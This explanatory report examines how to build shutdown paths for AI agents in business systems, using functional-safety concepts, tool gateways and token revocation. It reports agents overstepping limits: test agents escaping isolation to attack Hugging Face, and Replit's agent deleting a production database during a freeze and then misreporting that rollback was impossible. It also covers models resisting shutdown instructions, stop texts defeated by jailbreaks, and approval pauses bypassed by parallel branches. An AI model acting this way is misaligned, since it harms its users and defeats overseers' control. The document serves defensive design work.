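# Dependable shutdown paths for AI agents in business systems

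## What has to be stopped when an AI agent is stopped?

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies connect agents to their ledgers, mail servers, customer records and payment systems, where the agents match invoices, answer customers and change code. With this access, an agent can also do harm if the model misinterprets a task, a user gives a careless instruction, or a document contains hostile text that diverts the model from its task. Someone then has to disable the agent, often in a hurry, and the shutdown method has to work the first time.

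Lawmakers tend to picture the means of stopping an AI system as a button. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) argues that this clause leaves the hard questions open, including who may press the button and what counts as a safe state. Perez adds that agents pose their own difficulty because many actors share control of them, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

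Engineers in process plants and railways have worked on a related problem for much longer. In a discipline called functional safety, they build equipment that brings a dangerous process to a safe condition. They consider the whole chain that has to work, from the instrument that detects a problem to the valve that closes. For an agent, the corresponding chain is the shutdown path, which includes everything that must work for a stop to succeed, from detecting the problem to blocking the last effect. Identifying the parts of that path requires knowing how an agent acts.

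### From text to effect

When an AI agent is used to pay approved invoices, the company's program sends the model a block of text containing the instruction, the invoice and a description of the available tools, one of which makes payments. The model returns text, part of which gives the name of the payment tool, a supplier and an amount in a fixed format. This part is a tool call, a request by an agent to an outside service, and no money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The program reads the request, contacts the payment service and adds the reply to the conversation, and the model then produces its next piece of text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, with the application executing code in the middle. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*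 also says that the developer's application controls execution.

Engineers often call this program the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, defines it as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness may run on a company's own server while the model runs at a provider, or it may run partly or entirely at the provider. Where it runs determines whose staff can switch it off.

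The payment service acts only on requests that carry a token, a digital credential that proves a right of access, usually for a limited time. OpenAI recommends starting with a task token that ties the job to the user who started it and to the program doing the work. The harness exchanges that token for narrower, short-lived ones, each valid for a particular resource and action. OpenAI also advises companies to keep credentials out of the context window, the text that the model reads. In a system built this way, the harness or a separate credential service, not the model, holds the payment token and presents it to the payment service.

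If the token is valid, the service updates its records and transfers the money. This is an effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes in an outside system and that the agent cannot undo by itself.

Several pieces of conventional software stand between the model's text and its effect: the harness that runs the request, the service that issues tokens, and the payment system that accepts or rejects the call. Engineers can program any of them to refuse, whatever the model outputs. If a model responds to an order to stop with a thousand further payment requests and no program runs them, no money leaves the account. A company can therefore build a dependable stop without first solving the problem of making a model obey one. It still needs the conventional software to work, which is a hard but familiar engineering problem.

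The argument assumes what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that every action with an effect must pass through the point that can refuse it. Real systems break this condition when tools run outside the customer's harness. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure and can return their results within the same response. The customer's harness cannot refuse an individual server tool call. The customer can instead leave the tool out of the request or rely on the provider's controls. The same documentation shows that one response may contain more than one tool call, so a harness that checks for a stop signal only between responses may let several actions through at once.

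Other agents have a command shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. OpenAI warns that a shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. In July 2026, Perez recounts, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The controls around the agents had failed, but Hugging Face could still block them from its own systems. An invoice agent poses much less risk, but a company that relies on its harness alone to stop one is assuming that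 the agent has no other way out, and it ought to check that assumption.

### What people mean by "stop"

Since an agent has several parts, the word "stop" covers several operations, and they leave different things running.

| Operation | What happens | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The harness holds the agent before its next step and keeps its place, so that work can resume | Tool calls already on their way; other agents to which it has handed work |
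| Cancelling a run | The harness abandons the current task and drops the remaining steps | The same, and other runs of the same agent |
| Ending a process | The operating system or cloud host shuts down the program itself | Requests that outside services have accepted; copies on other machines; a restart by supervising software |
| Revoking access | The issuer withdraws a token or permission before it would expire | The program and the model, which go on producing requests; any service that does not check for withdrawn tokens |
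| Undoing effects | People or software restore a backup, correct a record or recall a payment | Whatever nobody can reverse, such as the disclosure of a secret |

People can mistake ending the agent's work for revoking its access. "Stopping execution and revoking authority are separate operations," according to OpenAI's security guide. Terminating a task might not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential does not halt work that has begun. Suppose the harness has given a reporting service a token to export supplier records, and an administrator then kills the invoice agent's process. The export continues because the reporting service does not depend on that process. Suppose instead that the administrator revokes the token but leaves the process running. A payment system that accepted an instruction one second earlier will still carry it out, and the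 harness will keep trying every other credential it has. A responder needs to be able to do both, and to know which systems each operation reaches.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority and then verify that downstream work has stopped. A company with one faulty connector then need not shut down its whole accounts department. But early in an incident, the responder may not know which authority is affected, and revoking the wrong one does not help. For cases of suspension or compromise, the same guide also recommends issuing no new tokens, ending the affected tasks and sessions, and sending a revocation signal to every downstream system. A company probably wants both a narrow and a broad stop, and a rule for when to use the broad one.

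Undoing effects differs from the other operations in the table because it comes after the damage. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome that an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This is a bad draft if the agent writes letters for a clerk to send, and a completed transfer if the agent sends money. OpenAI lists transfers of funds, changes to production systems and the transmission of protected information as effects that may be hard to contain or reverse. A stop only prevents effects that have not yet happened, so the worse the maximum completed effect, the earlier in the chain the stop has to happen.

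### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform that writes and hosts software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's own account, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

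Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's reply when Lemkin questioned it: "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The speed is plausible, since a database can delete a couple of thousand records in very little time, though the quotation is poor evidence for it. The agent also wrote that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. An agent's description of its own actions may be as wrong as the rest of its output. Anyone deciding how to respond to an incident needs records from the database or the harness.

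Lemkin learned of the deletion after it was over, but a faster response would not have been enough, because the freeze existed only as text in the model's input. No conventional software blocked changes while it was in force, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture. The development and production versions of the application shared a database, so the access that let the agent test its code also let it delete live data. Of the five operations in the table, only undoing was left, and it worked because a recoverable copy existed.

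Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduces, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and promising Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would be an enforceable freeze. Separating the databases looks like the stronger repair because it removes the agent's access to the production database by default, whatever instructions the model receives or ignores.

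Missing stops of this kind seem to be common. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop, while for economic and informational harms the gap was more often legal or institutional. The 80 percent figure probably makes successful stops look rarer than they are, since a stop that prevents all harm is unlikely to enter a collection of harms. The finding about agents fits the Replit incident, where Lemkin had the right to order a halt but no mechanism to enforce it.

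### A pressure vessel and its safety function

Engineers in the process industries faced a similar choice between trusting the normal controls and building something separate. In a tank of pressurized gas, for example, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range by adjusting flows. It can handle most disturbances, but a few are beyond its capacity, and sometimes the control system itself is broken.

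For those cases the plant has a second system. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a typical one. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure in the tank and sends the reading to a logic unit. The logic unit compares the reading with a "high high" threshold, set above the "high" threshold that only triggers an alarm. If the reading passes the "high high" threshold, the logic unit sends a command to a small electrically operated valve, often by switching a signal off, and this valve closes the large shutdown valve on the pipe. The sensor, logic unit and valves form one safety function, and if any of them fails, the pressure keeps rising.

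This second system has its own sensor and its own logic. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system to guard against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. In Lundteigen's description, when the shutdown system activates, it usually sends a command to the ordinary control system too, but engineers do not count that command as part of the safety function. A message telling an agent to stop belongs in the same category. Sending it does no harm and may help, but the safety case should not depend on it.

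Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the definitions of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The "equipment under control" is the plant or machinery that needs protection. Its control system receives signals from the process or an operator and sends signals that make the equipment behave as desired. If we apply these definitions to AI agents, the agent is the control system, and the ledger, the mail server and the bank account are the equipment that needs protection.

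| In the plant | In an agent system |
|---|---|
| Equipment under control: the tank | The business systems in which effects occur |
| Ordinary control system | The agent: model and harness |
| Sensor: the pressure transmitter | A monitor that counts tool calls or adds up payments, or a person watching a screen |
| Logic unit | A rule, kept outside the agent, that turns readings into an order to stop |
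| Final element: the shutdown valve | Whatever blocks the effect: a tool gateway, a token issuer, a hold on payments, a fence |

A tool gateway is a service between an agent and its tools that allows or refuses each tool call. A fence is a rule at the receiving service that refuses any further action under an authority that has been withdrawn. These are the closest equivalents to valves in an agent system. Unlike the tank in the example, which has one pipe to close, an agent may reach a dozen services by separate routes, and each route needs a valve at its end.

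The sensor may be the hardest part to carry over. Pressure is a single number, and everyone agrees on what too much of it means. OpenAI's security guide describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the supplier is approved and the amount is within limits, a monitor that checks only those two things would not flag the renewal. The renewal is still outside the agent's task, because it commits the company to a contract.

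### The vocabulary of functional safety

Engineers call the firing of a safety function a trip, whether it happens automatically or a person orders it. HSE distinguishes trips from interlocks, which block a particular dangerous action and then let operation continue. Interlocks reset themselves by nature, but trips should not unless someone has made an adequate case for it. Agent systems need the same distinction. A gateway that refuses one payment above a limit and accepts the next is an interlock. A trip removes the agent's ability to make any payments until a person restores it.

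The trip should bring the equipment to its safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. For the tank, this means a closed valve, and a designer can fit a spring that closes it if the power fails. A rough equivalent of this fail-safe default for agents is a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. But stopping is not always safe. Lundteigen's examples include an aircraft, which should continue to the nearest suitable airport, and a nuclear plant, which must keep its cooling water running. Some chemical plants have to finish a reaction before they can shut down. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving a balance between two accounts may need to finish the transfer before it stops.

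A demand is an event that calls for the safety function to respond. A duplicate payment run would be a demand on an invoice agent's shutdown path. A trip without a demand is a spurious trip. Rausand says a safety system's two main duties are to act when a real demand occurs and to avoid spurious trips. Spurious trips can do harm beyond lost production. Lundteigen gives the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving and makes the driver lose control. In an office the harm is usually slower to appear. After enough false alarms, staff may start looking for ways around the stop.

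Probability of failure on demand measures how reliable a shutdown path is. It is the chance that the path does not work when it is needed. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a function with a probability of 0.005, which may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If demands arise once a year, the hazardous event that follows a failure happens once in 200 years on average. HSE's figures for people are higher. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in ten demands, and allows once in a hundred only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures come from control rooms and are not measurements of office software, but they suggest that a shutdown path that depends on an employee noticing something odd and finding the right screen has at least a one-in-ten chance of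 failing, even before software failures are counted.

The standard uses this probability only for functions that are needed no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. This second measure applies to the stop function at a company that has to halt some agent every week, and to a tool gateway that checks every call. Such a gateway is closer to railway signalling than to an emergency valve. Lundteigen explains that signalling engineers cannot separate control from safety, because a single wrong green light can cause a collision at once, so they build the whole control system to the most demanding safety level. No one can offer that kind of assurance for a language model. The plant's arrangement of a simple protective system next to a complicated controller seems the better starting point for agents, though some parts of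 the protective system will work continuously, as signals do.

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults in a shutdown path. It is needed because parts of the path sit idle for long periods, and a valve that has stood open for a year may be stuck without anyone knowing. Lundteigen describes how technicians test a pressure transmitter. They close it off from the process, have the control room block the function's output so that production continues, pump the tubing up to the threshold, and check that the logic unit registers the reading and sets its output signal. Agent systems also have idle parts, such as a revocation command that nobody has run since the system went live or an administrator's emergency login that expired months ago.

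### An accounts-payable system

The following example illustrates this with an imaginary company and numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The company uses nine AI agents to pay its suppliers. One, the orchestrator, reads incoming invoices and assigns them to the other eight, called subagents. Each subagent compares its invoices with purchase orders and supplier records, writes ledger entries, messages suppliers when something does not match, and prepares payments. Each subagent makes 2.5 tool calls a second, so the eight together make 20 a second, or 1,200 a minute.

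Each subagent gets its authority by delegation, which means that another agent passes it some of its own authority. The subagent calls services with tokens that last 15 minutes, and once it holds a token it can keep calling them even if the orchestrator has stopped. To pay suppliers, subagents place payment instructions in a queue, and a separate release program sends them to the bank. The release program is ordinary software with its own credentials and contains no model.

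Suppose a subagent misreads a batch of credit notes as invoices and starts to pay them, and a clerk sees the first payment in the ledger. The clerk can cancel the orchestrator's run, which ends the assignment of new work, but eight subagents may still be working through the invoices they already have. Their tokens may remain valid for up to 15 minutes, the ledger and the mail server may still be handling recent calls, and the queue may hold payments that the release program will still send to the bank on schedule. To stop the agent in the sense that matters to the clerk, the shutdown has to cover all of these before the money leaves.

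## Where should the stop sit so that it does not fail together with the agent?

In the accounts-payable example, the clerk might have a stop button on the screen that lists the agents' work. Pressing it sends a message to the orchestrator over the company's message bus, the shared channel its programs use to communicate. If the agents have flooded the bus with requests, the stop message waits behind them. If hostile text in a credit note has diverted the model, the message may arrive but have no effect. In both cases, the fault that the clerk is trying to stop can also keep the button from working.

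### Why plants keep protection apart from control

If a process plant saved money by using one pressure transmitter for both the ordinary controller and the trip, a single fault could create a danger and remove the protection against it. If the transmitter stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep feeding gas into the tank, and the trip logic, comparing the same false reading with its threshold, would leave the valve open. This is the main reason engineers give the trip its own sensor and logic.

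The risk that the stop and the agent fail together also affects how a company should read its test results. Probability of failure on demand is the chance that the stop fails when someone needs it, and conditions are not typical then. A model might obey a stop message in all 100 tests on ordinary invoices and still ignore it after a hostile document has diverted the model, because the diversion changes how the model responds to everything, including the stop message.

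A separate protective system can also be much simpler than the controller. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, says that it is difficult to explain why machine-learning functions behave as they do, or to guarantee their performance. Engineers can test a rule far more thoroughly than an agent if all the rule does is refuse payments once a switch is off. They can also leave the rule unchanged when the company changes the agent's model, prompt or tools, which may happen every few weeks.

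ISO/IEC also describe how functional safety engineers focused on random breakdown when protective systems were pure hardware, then turned their attention to systematic failures when software was introduced. Systematic failures have a definite cause and go away only when someone changes the system's design, manufacture or operation. Duplication helps with random breakdown but does little about systematic failures, because two identical copies of a tool gateway with the same bug will let the same payment through.

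### What a shared fault does to two stops

A common cause of failure can raise the chance that two stops fail together more than people expect. Suppose a company can stop its invoice agent through a tool gateway or by revoking the agent's tokens, and each method fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both methods will fail on the same demand once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

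Now let 10 percent of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an expired password for the one administrator account that controls them. The shared part is then 0.001, and each stop keeps 0.009 of its own:

P(both fail) = 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081

Both stops now fail together about once in 925 demands, nearly eleven times as often as the independent pair. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of these joint failures.

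Adding a third stop under the same administrator account barely helps. All three would still fail together about once in 999 demands (0.009³ + 0.001). If the third stop were no more reliable but shared nothing with the first two, all three would fail about once in 92,500 demands. A company with money for one more safeguard should therefore check what it depends on before considering how reliable it is.

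The 10 percent is an assumption for the arithmetic. The true share is probably higher at a company that runs both stops in one cloud region, from one account, with one small team. People can be a shared cause too. If both stops depend on the same clerk to notice a problem, and the clerk misses one problem in ten, as HSE assumes for control-room operators, both will fail on at least one demand in ten, however good the software is.

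A simple way to look for shared causes of failure is to list separately what the agent and each stop need to work, such as an account, a cloud region, a login service, a message bus, a model, or a person. Anything that appears on more than one list deserves attention.

### Six places for a stop

A company can put a stop at several points between the model and the systems it affects. The table shows that exercise applied to six of them.

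| Place | What it cuts off | What it leaves running | What it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Further tool calls, if the model complies | The harness, tokens, calls under way, subagents that do not receive the message | The model, its input text, the harness that delivers the message |
| Agent framework | The next step of the run | Calls under way, subagents in other processes, tools that the provider runs | The process, its host, the message bus, files the agent can change |
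| Tool gateway | Every tool call that goes through it | The model and harness, routes around the gateway, calls already forwarded | Cloud region, administrator account, message bus |
| Identity provider | New tokens, and old ones at services that check for revocation | The program, and any service that accepts old tokens without checking | The login service, cloud region, administrator account |
| Host or network | The program or its connections | Copies on other machines, requests that services have accepted | Cloud region, cloud administrator account |
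| Model provider's service | New output from the model | The harness, valid tokens, calls under way, queued payments | The model and provider account, if the monitor uses them too |

An agent framework is a software library that developers use to build a harness, and most frameworks offer some way to cancel a run. Because this stop is conventional code, it does not rely on the model following an instruction to stop. But it usually runs in the same process as the agent, so a crash or hang affects both. An agent with a command shell could also overwrite the file that holds the stop setting, perhaps by accident while tidying a folder. In tests, framework stops have failed even without a crash, hang or overwritten file, when an agent ran several actions at once.

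The tool gateway is the first place on the list where a company can block the call itself from outside the agent's program. One gateway in front of the ledger, the mail server and the payment queue could block calls from all eight subagents at once. It would not stop payments already in the queue, because the release program sends those to the bank under its own credentials. To stop those payments, the company would need to put the release program behind the gateway too, or add a separate hold to the queue.

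An identity provider is the service that checks who a person or program is and issues the tokens. Okta, a large provider, has a procedure for cutting off an agent by revoking its tokens. But administrators often sign in through the same identity provider to reach the gateway's controls and the cloud console. If a runaway agent overloads it with token requests, the company may be unable to revoke tokens or log in to use its other stops. An emergency account that does not depend on the identity provider solves this, although someone then has to guard a very powerful password.

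Stopping the host machine works whatever state the agent's program is in. CrowdStrike, which mainly sells security software for laptops and servers, argues that the endpoint, meaning such a machine, is "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility." This claim is reasonable for an agent whose harness runs on the customer's own computers, but weaker for one that uses the provider's server tools, which run where the customer has no sensor. If monitoring data and stop commands travel over the same network as the agent's traffic, a responder who blocks the agent's network access may also lose sight of the agent.

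Cutting off the model is the least direct of the stops that do not rely on the model to comply. The harness soon runs out of things to do without new output, but it can still finish what the model has already requested. It may also switch to a second provider when the first stops responding, which is a common way to keep a service available. If the monitor depends on the first provider and has no backup, the agent then keeps working while the monitor is down.

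### Testing stops made of text

An instruction to the model is the easiest stop to add, but it shares the most with the agent. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, use a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how well such stops work. They test the case where a website's operator wants to halt somebody else's agent and can only put text on a page. A company stopping its own agent has more options, but if it relies on a message, it too depends on the model complying with what is in its input.

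Lee and colleagues gave web agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including collecting personal data and scanning a shop's website for security holes. They worded the requests with ten known jailbreak patterns, which get a model to accept a task it would otherwise refuse. They inserted a stop text into the second page of each run, so every agent that had not already refused received it. The results are therefore an upper limit, because in ordinary use an agent might never open the page or might drop the text from its context.

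Lee and colleagues compared four stop texts. One was a handwritten command in the style that attackers use to hijack agents. Another was a legal notice citing computer misuse laws. A third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimized to provoke a refusal. The last, AutoGuard, was a passage hidden in the page's code. They chose it by testing 100 candidates on several models and keeping the one that was best at getting models to treat the task as illegitimate.

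The main measure excludes runs in which the agent refused before reaching the stop text. It counts the remaining runs in which the agent halted as soon as it reached the text, before taking any harmful action. Lee and colleagues also gave 250 legitimate tasks to an agent based on GPT-5.2, with and without the stop texts.

| Stop text | Harmful runs halted at once, mean over models and set-ups | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
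|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimized string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Even the best text failed in more than half of the runs on average, though results varied widely. AutoGuard had the highest rate in the study, halting 98 percent of the runs that reached it in an agent that used Grok-4.3 and also processed images. That is still about one failure in 53 demands. Averaged over all the stop texts, the rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma 4, so a company that changed its agent's model could lose most of the stop's effectiveness without changing the stop itself.

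The results also show a common cause of failure, since the same input made the agent dangerous and weakened the stop. In one set-up, Lee and colleagues added a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task, which told the agent to ignore stop signals in web pages. With Grok-4.3, AutoGuard's success fell from 71 to 31 percent of all runs. A stop that appeals to the model's respect for the law is also of little use once the model's safety training has been removed. When Lee and colleagues tested a model that other developers had altered in this way, the legal notice worked in 0.16 percent of runs, while the handwritten command and AutoGuard still worked in 36 and 39 percent.

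The loss of legitimate work matters less to a company that wants its own agent to stop whatever it is doing. But it also suggests that anyone who can get text into an agent's input, through a web page or perhaps an email, may be able to halt it. A text channel can therefore have spurious trips caused by strangers as well as missed trips.

These numbers may not apply directly to an office, because Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and did not check whether the harmful tasks succeeded. Developers also train models to give more weight to instructions from the user or operator than to text on a page, so a company's own stop message might work better. Newer models may do better or worse. In other experiments, models have resisted instructions to shut down. This evidence is far from enough to support a claim of one failure in 100 demands, and a company would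 have to make that claim separately for each model it uses.

### Supervision from outside the model

An agent's statements about its own conduct are a poor guide to what it will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun." The agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the database file several times and tried to run code to delete the record. In another run, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. The study covered seven models, all now old, and only four tasks, so it cannot establish how common such behavior is today. The examples still show that a shutdown path should not treat "I have stopped" in an agent's output as confirmation.

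Yu and colleagues look to an older design called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a controller that performs well but is unverified with a verified safety controller that can override it while the system is running. The safety guarantee rests on the safety controller and the switch between the two, however complicated the unverified controller is.

For the invoice agent, the second controller might be a short program that pays only recurring invoices that match a purchase order and leaves everything else for a clerk. This program is easy to build, but the switch that hands control to it is harder, because it needs a definition of "unsafe" that conventional software can check before an action takes effect. In an example from OpenAI's security guide, an invoice agent renews a subscription outside its task, and that payment would pass a check on supplier and amount. A company can still build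 a Simplex-style limit on total payments per hour, which is crude but doesn't require understanding the agent's reasons.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer is difficult, since a language model's failures come from probabilistic reasoning rather than explicit errors in logic. They propose a supervision layer that compares an agent's stated intention with its action, tracks what has already happened, and can end the run. When they applied it to recorded failures, it caught the violations and raised no alarms on the harmless cases. A replay is a fairly weak test, though, because the recorded agent cannot try another route after the layer blocks the first.

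ISO/IEC's technical report covers the same division of labor. Its scope includes using AI inside a safety function and using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. The second arrangement is the relevant one for an agent's shutdown path. The report's architectural measures include mechanisms that detect when to switch, a supervision function that keeps a system's behavior within safe limits, and redundancy with diversity, meaning backups that differ from one another. Diversity addresses the problem of two identical gateways sharing one bug. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and its main concern is harm to people, property and the environment. A finance department can use the same patterns, but the report does not give failure rates for that department's systems.

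Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in a report on managing the risks of AI agents, a companion to their latest Singapore Consensus, which sets out AI safety research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report's eighth principle, interruptibility, means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. They ask developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate "outside the agent's reasoning loop as system-level privileges." They also want monitoring for drift in an agent's behavior to run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reports.

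The principle requires a stop to be outside both the model's reasoning and the agent's reach, and a stop can meet one condition without the other. A cancel function in the agent framework is outside the model's reasoning because it is conventional code, but it may still be within the agent's reach if the agent can edit files or end processes on the same machine. Bengio and colleagues cite stricter advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane that the agent cannot tamper with. A control plane is the set of systems used to issue management commands. The authority suggests placing the kill switch in the infrastructure or the orchestration layer. Using the orchestration layer needs care because, in the accounts-payable company, the orchestrator is itself an agent, and a stop that depends on it would share its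 model and its faults.

The companion report describes where practice is converging. For example, Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a process. This agreement is some evidence, since many of the contributors build or evaluate agents, but it doesn't show how often a separate stop works.

### CrowdStrike's kill switch

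Companies can now buy a stop that sits outside the agent. In November 2026, CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch, which it says gives "quick control over AI model access" and lays the foundation for coordinated containment of agents across its Falcon security platform (CrowdStrike, 2026). In the table's terms, it is a stop on the route to the model provider's service.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the agent's requests to its models pass through an AI gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or a connected one from another vendor, and that a security team can use the gateway to block them. The model provider's service keeps running for everyone else. CrowdStrike is still developing controls for endpoints, cloud environments, identities, online business software and browsers. It plans to add the ability to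 terminate programs on endpoints soon but has given no date.

In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, a CNBC report, Subin (2026) writes that the tool lets security teams stop agents, prevent them from restarting and cut off their access to the company's network. Subin also writes that it uses AI gateways to block access to models, and that a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to restore it. The narrower description in EconoTimes fits CrowdStrike's own summary better, so a buyer should probably assume that the switch blocks access to models and ask for a demonstration of anything more.

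For the accounts-payable company, blocking the models would stop all nine agents from making new decisions if they all reach their models through the gateway. It would not by itself revoke the subagents' tokens or hold the payment queue. Before relying on the switch as part of a shutdown path, the company would want to know how long the block takes under load, what happens to tool calls the model has already requested, whether the harness can reach a model by another route, and what the gateway does when it fails. Neither news report gives test results on these points. Relying on a person to decide adds delay and the risk of human error, but it also guards against some spurious trips.

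### The case against an outside stop

Some people doubt that outside stops are worth the trouble. Subin reports that critics consider a stop button impractical because it would have to work in many different systems, data centers and models. An engineer in the accounts department might also object that a gateway costs money to build and run, delays every call, and stops healthy agents when it breaks. It may also hold credentials for many services, which makes it an attractive target.

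The gateway adds delay and downtime, but a company can estimate both. Each subagent in the example makes 2.5 tool calls a second, or one every 400 milliseconds. If the gateway adds 20 milliseconds to each call, the work takes 5 percent longer. If the gateway is available 99.9 percent of the time and no calls go through when it is down, the company loses just under nine hours of agent work a year. Most suppliers will not notice an invoice paid a few hours late. But the same outage could be serious for an agent that handles urgent customer requests, so the company may need a second gateway or staff who can take over.

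Some outside stops, such as revoking tokens or shutting down a host, avoid the delay because they don't affect ordinary calls until someone uses them. Most companies already have the systems for both, so these stops cost little to add, but they need proof tests because they normally sit idle.

The most serious of these objections is that the gateway adds a new point of failure, because a badly placed gateway can make things worse. If the agent's administrator account can change the gateway's rules, an attacker who takes over that account controls both the agent and the stop, and has the gateway's credentials. The remedy is to give the gateway a separate account, little code and no language model, and to keep another stop that does not depend on the gateway.

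A company needs a dependable block on each route through which an agent can cause a serious effect. In the accounts-payable example there are only three: the ledger, the mail server and the payment queue. The company does not need a single button that reaches everything, and complexity is a strong objection to building one. Where an agent has hundreds of connections, the company should first remove the ones the agent does not need. This follows the order of priority that ISO/IEC take from IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices. Replit's separation of its development and production databases was an example of inherently safe design.

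How much to spend then depends on what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect. The stop in the framework may be enough for an agent that only drafts letters. If an agent can pay suppliers, the company should have a stop at the gateway or the payment queue, and a second one that doesn't depend on the same account, cloud region or login.

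## Do the stop controls in agent frameworks hold when actions run in parallel?

Agent frameworks usually include three stop controls: a pause for human approval, a cancel function and a timeout. All three tend to work when the agent takes one action at a time, as in a demonstration, but they are less reliable when several actions run at once. This happens whenever a model's response contains more than one tool call or a workflow splits into branches.

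In July 2026, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested the stop controls in six widely used frameworks and published the results as *Stop Means Stop*. None of the six met all of Khan's conditions. In the most serious failure, an action goes ahead while a person is still deciding whether to allow it.

### What the controls should guarantee

Khan tested four conditions:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that ought to wait for the decision takes effect.
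- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- Resuming a paused run does not repeat anything it has already done.
- After a cancel or a timeout, none of the run's remaining actions takes effect.

Vendors' wording encourages users to expect that a pause stops the whole run. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the documentation for the approval pause in its LangGraph framework, describes a way to "pause graph execution." NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, the release notes for OpenAI's Agents SDK, describes agents that "pause execution until a person approves or rejects sensitive tool calls." In a LangChain forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, one user tells another that there is no partial interrupt inside a run.

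An operator who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait, regardless of how the framework schedules its work. A maintainer could argue that a pause was only meant to hold one branch. Khan accepts this for unrelated work, such as a database lookup, which can safely continue.

### How a payment gets past an approval pause

Suppose a developer at the accounts-payable company builds a subagent's workflow in LangGraph. After the subagent reads an invoice, the workflow splits into two branches. One pauses for a clerk to approve the invoice, and the other makes the payment. The developer assumes the pause will also hold the payment.

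1. LangGraph starts both branches in the same superstep, its name for a batch of steps that run together.
2. The approval branch calls the interrupt function and stops.
3. The payment branch keeps running, because the interrupt suspends only the branch that called it. It puts the payment in the queue.
4. The superstep ends, and LangGraph passes the approval request to the application.
5. The clerk reads the request and rejects it, but the payment is already in the queue.

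A faster clerk could not stop the payment, because the request appears on the screen only after the payment branch has finished. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting.

To test whether this held beyond a few hand-built examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval step and one to three steps with effects. All 577 effects in the same superstep as the approval went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later superstep did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on its own branch.

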